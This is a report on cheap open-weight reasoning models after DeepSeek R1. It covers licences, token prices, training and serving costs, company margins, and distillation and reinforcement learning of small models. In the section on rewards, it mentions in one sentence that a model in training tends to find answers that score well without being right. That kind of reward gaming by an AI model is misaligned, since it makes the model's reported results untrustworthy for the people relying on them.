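# Low-cost open-weight reasoning models after DeepSeek and the economics of building on them

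## What open-weight reasoning models are and what DeepSeek released

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that anyone can download and run, and that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Such models began to matter commercially on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1. It came close to the best American reasoning models on tests of mathematics and science, at about one twenty-seventh of the price of its nearest rival. Many cheap open-weight models have followed, and startups building products on AI now have far more models to choose from than in 2024, at a much wider range of prices.

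### Weights, tokens and reasoning

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts during training. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so others can run the model and train it further. The owner of a closed model keeps them private, and customers can use the model only through the owner's service or an authorised cloud company.

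Companies often call open-weight models open-source, but the terms mean different things. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can publish a model's weights and withhold the training data and code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. For most startups the weights are enough, because a company that holds a copy can adapt it to its own work and the developer cannot take it back.

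Models process and generate text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. Sellers quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and another for output (what the model writes). Output usually costs several times more because a model can process a whole input at once but has to generate output one token at a time.

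A reasoning model is trained to write out its working before answering. This improves accuracy, especially in mathematics and programming, where an early mistake carries through to later steps. Writing out the working also uses more tokens, and sellers charge for them at the output rate.

### Three ways to get a model

The simplest way is to buy access from the owner. The startup sends text over the internet to the owner's programming interface, gets text back and pays by the token. It needs no hardware of its own, but it has to accept any changes the owner makes to the price or the model.

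For an open-weight model, the startup can instead use an inference host, a company that runs such models on its own hardware and also charges by the token. Or it can self-host, which means running the downloaded model on hardware that it owns or rents. This hardware is built around accelerators, specialised chips, most often Nvidia's, that do the arithmetic of AI models. A startup that rents accelerators pays by the hour even when no requests arrive, so the cost of a token depends on utilisation, the share of full capacity in use. If a server is idle three quarters of the time, each token costs four times as much as it would at full utilisation.

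In September 2026, DeepSeek began sending every request for its flagship, V4-Pro, to a newer and cheaper model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Customers of DeepSeek's service had no say in the change. But DeepSeek had published V4-Pro's weights, so anyone who preferred the old model could still run it or look for a host that did.

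### The release of R1

DeepSeek built R1 by post-training V3, a general-purpose model whose weights it had published a month earlier. Post-training is the further training of an existing model to fit it to particular tasks or behaviour. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* divides R1's post-training into four stages. R1 kept V3's architecture, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are used for any one token. A small gating network picks a few groups of parameters, the "experts", for each token and skips the rest. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, since every expert has to be in memory in case the network picks it.

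R1's licence was unusually generous. DeepSeek (2025) released the code and weights under the MIT License, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work. It also changed its terms to let customers use R1's outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. On the same day, DeepSeek published six small models it had distilled from R1. It reported that those with 32 and 70 billion parameters matched o1-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's reasoning models.

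R1 also showed its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI charged for the reasoning tokens of its o1 models but showed customers only a summary of them. Developers could read R1's reasoning to find where an answer had gone wrong, and anyone distilling a model from R1 could train on the full text.

R1's price drew the most comment. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, with a discount to $0.14 for cached input (input its servers still held from an earlier request). OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). R1 was also cheaper per token than the general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. DeepSeek's low reported training cost drew almost as much attention as the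 price, and within a week chipmakers' shares had dropped sharply.

OpenAI had already released the full o1 when R1 came out, and Taboga puts R1 broadly level with o1 on the mathematics and science tests published at release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a weaker result for R1, using a single index that covers several years of models. On that index, the first closed model on sale to the public that scored as high as R1 came out 130 days earlier, the day OpenAI launched o1-preview. On that measure, R1's price should be compared with o1-preview's.

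Token prices are a poor guide to the price of a finished job. For a 1,000-token question that takes 8,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, R1 would have cost about 1.9 cents at its launch price, and o1-preview about 52 cents if it used as many tokens. GPT-4o, answering in 500 tokens without reasoning, would have cost about 0.75 cents. R1 was therefore far cheaper than o1-preview but more than twice as expensive as GPT-4o, although each of its tokens cost less than a quarter as much as GPT-4o's. What matters to a buyer is cost per task, which is the total price of finishing a piece of work, including all tokens, retries and repairs.

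### Why open weights cap the price

A closed model has one owner, who sets the price. Once the weights are public and the licence allows resale, anybody who can rent accelerators can sell the same model. Taboga argues that the rental cost therefore limits what any seller can charge. Suppose a rented server costs $40 an hour and generates 20 million tokens an hour when kept busy, so the host's cost is $2 per million tokens. If the developer charges $10 per million, the host can charge $4 for the same model and still make money. To hold its price, the developer has to offer something that is not in the weights, such as speed or reliability, or release a better closed model.

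R1 fits the argument fairly well. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, lists R1 at $0.70 and $2.50 (OpenRouter, *DeepSeek*, 2025). That is slightly more than DeepSeek charged at launch, so the listing is no evidence that competition drove the price below DeepSeek's own. But the other sellers limit how much DeepSeek can charge. If it had tripled its rates, its customers could have bought the same model elsewhere for little more than before.

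The ceiling depends on the licence, though. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026 under its own licence. A company that sells models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that almost every cloud platform that resells models is over that threshold. Willison found seven hosts already selling K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. This doesn't prove that the licence kept the price up, since the weights had only just come out and K3 is expensive to run. But Moonshot can set terms for its large resellers, a power DeepSeek gave up over R1.

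### What followed R1

The main releases since then, with the size of each model where it helps to place it:

- **March 2025.** Google's Gemma 3, a family of up to 27 billion parameters that fits on one accelerator. It has no reasoning mode.
- **April 2025.** Alibaba's Qwen3, a family running from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, in which the user can switch the reasoning on or off.
- **July 2025.** Moonshot's Kimi K2, with 1 trillion parameters and 32 billion active, as described by Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*.
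- **August 2025.** OpenAI's gpt-oss, in versions of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, the company's first open-weight language models since 2019.
- **24 April 2026.** DeepSeek's V4 in preview: V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion, both under the MIT License, as Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, reported.
- **May and June 2026.** Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, one of the few very large American models in a list otherwise led by Chinese laboratories, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).
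- **16 July 2026.** Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active, per the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The weights came later that month.
- **August 2026.** Two small models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on a Mac or on a PC with one graphics card, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which set a record on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for how fast it gathered likes, according to the Chinese news account in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).
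- **10 September 2026.** DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, again under the MIT License, as Doets (2026), in *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, reported.
- **4 November 2026.** The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3 and which Moonshot trained further on coding, financial research and long-running tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).
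- **1 December 2026.** Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight language model, with 1.1 trillion parameters and 55 billion active, as listed in TrustList's *Ergo* (2026).

Closed models have stayed ahead of open-weight ones. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Ergo was 175 days behind.

### Small models and low-cost models

Most of the models on that list will not run on hardware a startup is likely to have in its office. A small model runs on a single accelerator or a good laptop, which means it has up to roughly 35 billion parameters. A low-cost model is cheap to use, whatever its size. The two often go together, but neither guarantees the other.

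A machine's memory limits which models it can run. Developers commonly compress a model to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. At that size, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 14 gigabytes, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes can hold both the model and the text it is processing. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. The copy of its model card on Dell's site lists a data-centre server with Nvidia B300 accelerators as the compatible machine. Analysts expect few users to run K3 themselves, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*.

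Price depends mainly on how many parameters a model uses for each token, how heavily the seller uses its machines and how much profit the seller wants. V4.1-Flash is almost as large as R1 but uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each it writes. Its output costs just over a quarter of what R1's did at launch. The older V4-Flash was even cheaper before DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, according to the rates in *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. All five models in the table are too large to run on a laptop, and their output prices differ by a factor of more than fifty.

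| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Input / output price per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, at launch | 671 billion | 37 billion | $0.55 / $2.19 | Taboga |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, before August 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | $0.14 / $0.28 | *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | $0.15 / $0.60 | The Next Web, Doets |
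| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $3 / $15 | Taboga, Moonshot AI |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | $1 / $3 | TrustList |

Kimi K3 is a large model that Taboga describes as near the frontier, with a price to match. V4.1-Flash is also large, but low-cost. A small model can be expensive if a startup rents an accelerator for it and sends it only a few hundred requests a day.

Small models are also somewhat less capable. Mozilla compared the best scores for different sizes of hardware on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one accelerator scored twenty-three points below. Twenty-three points is a large gap, given that Kimi K3 scored 57 when it came out. Whether it matters depends on the job, since sorting support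 emails takes much less capability than repairing a large program.

These models raise two questions for a startup. The first is what it has gained, which depends on whether low token prices lead to a low cost per task at a quality its customers will accept, and whether it can now build things it could not have afforded before. The second is whether it depends less on the frontier providers, the companies that sell the most capable current models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Open weights give it other suppliers to choose from, and some companies already use routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model they think can handle it. But moving has a switching cost in money, time and risk, because prompts, tests and software that suit one model may not suit the next. A startup that moves all its work from OpenAI to Moonshot also still depends on a single supplier.

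## What developers report about the cost of training and running their models

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on, at $5.576 million. DeepSeek said when it published the figure that it was an estimate of the rent for one training run, at an assumed hourly rate. In January 2025 investors nevertheless treated it as evidence of how much computing the whole industry would need.

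### The bill for V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost of training V3 from GPU-hours, each of which is one accelerator running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 accelerator made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. Pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so this stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending V3 to longer documents took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took only 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by $2, its assumed hourly rent for an H800.

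DeepSeek trained R1 from the pre-trained version of V3. It published the cost of this extra training later in 2025, in a supplement to the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Most of the money went on R1-Zero, an experimental precursor to R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. At each step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, software checked the answers, and the training made the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. The full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts and took 198 hours on 512 accelerators, at a cost of about four cents per attempt. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training R1 itself then took about 80 hours on the same machines.

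| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

Turning the base model into R1 cost $294,000, which is 5% of the total and about a year or two of one senior engineer's pay. For a startup, this figure matters more than the total because anyone can download the base model, which accounts for the rest.

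### What the bill leaves out

DeepSeek wrote that the V3 figure excludes its earlier research and its trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The same report describes some of those experiments. For example, DeepSeek tested lower-precision arithmetic on models of two smaller sizes, with about a trillion tokens of training text, before using it for V3. It had also worked out V3's main design features on an earlier model, V2. For R1, it first tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, and did not report what that work cost.

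Neither total covers salaries, data collection, buying the machines or any runs that DeepSeek abandoned before the final one. DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, and the totals use a rental price to estimate each model's share of the cluster's cost. If an H800 costs $30,000, the 2,048 GPUs in it would cost $61 million before servers and networking, eleven times the reported training cost of V3.

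SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, made the best-known objection in *DeepSeek Debates*, published on 31 January 2025. It argued that pre-training is only a small part of what a model costs, and it estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. That estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million because it covers all the machines the company could use for experiments, training and serving customers, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the rent for the hours that one model used. SemiAnalysis disputed the popular reading that $6 million is enough to build a laboratory that can make a model like V3.

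DeepSeek has since answered part of the objection. In January 2025 nobody outside the company knew what R1's reinforcement learning had cost, but the supplement now gives the hours for each stage. DeepSeek also disclosed the A100 experiments, but not their cost. For the research programme as a whole, there are still only outside estimates of the cost.

Leading companies all spend far more on research and development than on any single training run. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, and Anthropic $4.1 billion, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. Epoch noted that much of this goes to experiments rather than the final training of any model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers a single training run, so it is not comparable with these totals.

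### Checking the training figures

Outsiders can partly check the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training cost to V3's design and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, which is therefore about what a model of this design should need. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, was only about half of DeepSeek's because the calculation assumes a lower accelerator price of roughly $1.16 an hour. At $4 an hour, the reported hours would have cost $11.2 million. The formulas can't be used to estimate how many other runs DeepSeek made before this one.

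Other developers report costs of the same order of magnitude. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects several of them. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per hour, though OpenAI used H100s, which are faster than DeepSeek's GPUs. Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, took about 1.4 million H100 hours, or about $2.75 million. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $530,000 on three weeks of reinforcement learning for its M1 model, nearly twice the cost of R1's reinforcement learning.

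Estimates for the largest models of the period are much higher. Taboga quotes figures from Stanford's AI Index of about $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Like V3's figure, these cover only the computing for training, so the comparison is reasonable. V3's design explains much of its advantage over Llama, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses.

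DeepSeek has disclosed less about training costs since V3. The V3 report gave GPU-hours in its abstract, but the abstracts and introductions of the V4 report and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the amount of training text and no hours or dollars. The cost can still be roughly estimated, because training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, close to the published prediction. It gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for V4.1-Flash, which has 16 billion and trained on 45 trillion. If each operation cost what it did for V3, pre-training would have cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and $7 million for V4.1-Flash. Post-training would add to that, probably by a larger share than in 2024, since DeepSeek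 describes scaling up its reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. That limit is about thirty times V3's total and ten times V4-Pro's. At V3's cost per operation, training at that limit would cost roughly $160 million, which is within the range of the Stanford estimates for models two or three years older.

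Kaplan's statement weakens the case that a frontier model now needs a training run that only a few companies can afford. It does not show that Claude models cost as little to train as DeepSeek's, because it gives only an upper limit. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Epoch's account of companies spending heavily on experiments. Outsiders have less information for judging Anthropic's figure than DeepSeek's, because anyone can download V3, count its parameters and work out how much compute it needs per token, which nobody outside Anthropic can do for Claude.

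### Why the models are cheap to run

A language model produces each token by multiplying numbers by its parameters, layer after layer. A mixture-of-experts model does less of this arithmetic because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers each have 256 groups of parameters called experts. Each of these layers selects eight experts for each token and also uses one that is shared by all tokens. Each token therefore uses only 5.5% of the parameters, and V3 does about as much arithmetic as a conventional model one eighteenth of its size. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash is more selective, using 6 of 384 experts plus a shared one, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source software.

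The design is efficient only if tokens spread evenly across experts. If most went to a few, the accelerators holding the others would sit idle. During V3's training, DeepSeek added a small correction to each expert's score, lowering the score of experts with too many tokens and raising the score of those with too few.

Memory also adds to the cost of running a model. A model uses all the earlier text to write each new token. To avoid reprocessing that text every time, the server stores a set of numbers for each earlier token at every layer, called the KV cache after the "keys" and "values" in it. In the standard design, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token per layer. V3 stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. At two bytes a number, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes 7 gigabytes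 instead of 400. A single H800 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Most of V3's rivals already shrank the cache to a lesser degree, so V3's advantage over them was smaller than this comparison suggests.

DeepSeek has continued to reduce the memory and computation its models need. It reports that, at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache as the earlier V3.2 and 27% of the computation for each new token. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, partly because several layers share one set of cached values, so a million-token text takes less than a gigabyte. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their cached values from the output of the lower 20, and most input tokens never pass through the upper half. The model therefore uses only half as many parameters to read a token as to write one. This saving matters most for agents, which are programs that let a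 model carry out a long task in many steps, because agents read far more than they write.

A third saving comes from storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which takes less memory and, on chips built for it, less time. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed over 16. When numbers share a scale, one unusually large value forces coarse rounding on all the rest, so DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also kept the most sensitive operations at higher precision. In its tests, the error that training tries to reduce stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. V4 stores its experts in 4 bits, which halves their memory again but does not yet save time, because today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

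Most of these savings depend on serving many users at once. When V3 is generating text, DeepSeek spreads its experts over 320 accelerators, with one expert on each. A single user's token would use a handful of them at each layer and leave hundreds idle. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that when thousands of people send requests at the same time, every expert gets enough tokens to keep its accelerator busy. DeepSeek also processes prompts and generates text on separate machines, because the first is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic and the second by how fast it can fetch data from memory.

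The smallest setup that DeepSeek describes as efficient for V4.1-Flash uses 64 accelerators for reading prompts and 64 for writing responses. A startup can download the same weights, but it won't get the same cost per token without that much hardware and traffic.

Some requests need very little computing because most of their input has already been processed. An agent working through a long document, for example, sends much the same text at every step with a little added. DeepSeek saves its processed version of the earlier text on disk and loads it when the same text is sent again, so it can sell this cached input at a discount.

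### What DeepSeek says it earns from serving

DeepSeek published its costs for serving V3 and R1 together for one day, from 27 to 28 February 2025. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. At $2 an hour per H800, the day cost $87,072, or about 11 cents per million input and output tokens combined.

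DeepSeek also calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had sold every token at R1's prices. About $48,000 of that would have come from the 342 billion cached input tokens, $146,000 from the other 266 billion input tokens, and $368,000 from output. DeepSeek reported a profit margin of 545% of cost. As a share of revenue, which is how companies usually state gross margin, the margin is 85%.

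DeepSeek added that its real revenue was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. The figure therefore describes the system's efficiency but not its actual profit. Even so, sales at 16% of the theoretical amount would have covered the rent.

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software that serves V4.1-Flash. One cluster now handles 155 trillion tokens a day, two hundred times the traffic of the whole service in February 2025. Riley's *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (2026) reports that each accelerator brings in $38 an hour at off-peak prices. Most of the cluster's tokens are cheap because 96% of input came from cache, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架 AI降本迈入系统效率时代* (2026).

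Commentators quickly used the $38 figure to estimate a profit margin. Zephyr, an investment researcher who posts on X, assumed that 97% of tokens were cached input, 2% were new input and 1% were output, according to 龙 in *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*. The off-peak list prices in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) work out, per million tokens, to $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output. At those prices, Zephyr's mix would bring in about 1.2 cents per million tokens, half of it from output. To earn $38 an hour, an accelerator would have to process 3.2 billion tokens an hour, nearly all of them loaded from storage.

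Zephyr assumed that an accelerator costs $1.50 to $6 an hour and calculated a gross margin of 84% to 96%. The bottom of that cost range looks too low. Among Nvidia chips, DeepInfer runs only on the recent Blackwell generation. One of these chips, the B200, rented for $8.77 an hour on the spot market on the day of DeepSeek's announcement. At that price the margin is 77%, before storage, networking and staff. 腾讯科技 points out that DeepSeek has not disclosed how many of the tokens anyone paid for. If an accelerator cost $10 an hour with everything included, a host would have to sell 26% of the theoretical amount to break even.

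Outsiders can test the engineering behind such claims because the weights and much of the software are public. In *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, SemiAnalysis measured about 72,000 tokens a second from each B300, a later Blackwell chip, on agents' programming work. It put the cost at $0.009 per million tokens of all kinds, at hardware prices that only the largest buyers get. On Zephyr's mix of tokens, V4-Pro's off-peak prices would bring in about six times that cost. This supports DeepSeek's broad claim that a well-run service can earn several times its hardware cost at very low prices, though the estimate depends on a guess about the mix.

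Performance in the same tests depended heavily on software. SemiAnalysis reported that V4 ran poorly on AMD's accelerators at launch, and that AMD's engineers raised its speed more than a hundredfold in 26 days. Nvidia's serving software also needed fixes before it ran the model well. DeepSeek has not released some of what makes its own system fast, including the code that manages the cache and balances the load between machines. It said these parts are too closely tied to its internal systems to release, and published a description of how they work.

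On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released a version of DeepInfer for Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese companies can buy without an American export licence. Each card brings in 118 yuan (about $17) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026). That is less than half the Nvidia figure, but Ascend may still be worthwhile for a Chinese host that can't get Blackwell chips.

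### Margins in company accounts

OpenAI's gross margin was about 33% in 2025, down from 40% the year before, and Anthropic expected about 40%, according to reports in The Information cited by 腾讯科技. Both fell short of their own forecasts, partly because inference cost more than they expected. Theoretical margins are higher because they assume that every token is sold at list price. A real company has to keep spare machines for busy hours, serve free users, and sell flat monthly subscriptions to people who use far more than they pay for.

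Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM family of open-weight models, is the closest comparison to DeepSeek because it makes most of its money by selling tokens. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of its 954 million yuan in revenue came from its developer platform and API. *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) reports that Zhipu's inference cost per token had fallen by about 80% since the start of the year, and that the gross margin on its API business rose to 24.6%, from −0.4% a year earlier.

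If prices had held, an 80% fall in cost would have given a break-even business a margin of about 80%. Zhipu's margin was less than a third of that, even though it raised its prices three times during 2026. Much of the saving may have come too late to affect most of the half-year. Customers may also have moved towards cheaper models and cached tokens, which lower both average cost and average revenue. Zhipu is a listed company and has to publish accounts, so its margin reflects what customers paid. That margin is well under half of even the cautious estimates for DeepSeek.

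## Experiments in training small models to reason

DeepSeek spent about $294,000 turning a base model into R1, but R1 is far too large for most startups to run themselves. Researchers have since applied the same kinds of training to models that fit on a laptop or phone, and some report spending a few thousand dollars or less. Several of these small models match much larger ones in competition mathematics but do worse on questions that need broad knowledge. The evidence on long, multi-step work is mixed.

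### Copying a teacher and practising against a checker

In distillation, the developer collects questions, has a stronger model (the teacher) write out its reasoning and answer for each one, and removes the examples that look bad. A smaller model (the student) then trains on the remaining texts, much as a base model trains on ordinary text. The student predicts each token in the teacher's text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token the teacher wrote more likely. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. It does not reward correct answers, so the student also learns any mistakes left in the teacher's reasoning.

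Reinforcement learning doesn't require a teacher model, but it does require software that can check whether an answer is right. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for R1-Zero has two equally weighted parts. The model gets an accuracy reward if its final answer matches the known one or, for programming, if its code passes the tests, and a format reward for putting its reasoning between the proper markers. The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. DeepSeek chose not to score these questions with a second neural network, because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being right.

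The training loop scores each attempt at a question relative to the others in its group of 16. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if four attempts are right and earn 1 and twelve are wrong and earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason a weak model gains little from practising on hard questions.

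### The models distilled from R1

DeepSeek used distillation to train the six small models it released with R1. It fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples generated by R1, and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives their scores on AIME, LiveCodeBench (problems from programming contests) and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 70% on it.

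| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 16.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 37.6 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 50.4 | 39.6 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
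| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 32.9 | 49.9 |

Even the smallest distilled model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. Much of that lead comes from writing more, since GPT-4o answers without reasoning first. On another set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens per problem and R1 averaged 8,793. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model scored 16 points below GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Size mattered more for science than for mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME but six points higher on GPQA, although the two models come from different families.

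DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 40.2 on LiveCodeBench and 55.0 on GPQA, well below the distilled model of the same size on all three. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation.

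*Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model an average of 71.6 across four tests, compared with 58.5 for the model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The French company Mistral found a smaller difference in a similar comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model, with averages of 60.7 for distillation and 58.9 for reinforcement learning alone. A lead of under two points would not justify much extra expense.

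The success of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. But another 7-billion-parameter model, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. A small model can improve through reinforcement learning if its earlier training taught it enough mathematics to solve some of the problems.

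### s1 and its thousand examples

The best-known low-budget replication, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), came within weeks of R1. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked examples. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 accelerators, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour.

To choose their thousand examples, Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and used one of Google's Gemini models to write the reasoning and answer for each. After removing faulty examples, they dropped every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already answer, which left 24,496. They then drew questions from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with longer reasoning. Only 53.6% of the answers in the final set were correct. They kept the wrong ones because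 they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

Muennighoff and colleagues also added a technique for use after training, which they call budget forcing. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. The benefit levelled off after about six repeats, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

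| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, after training | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
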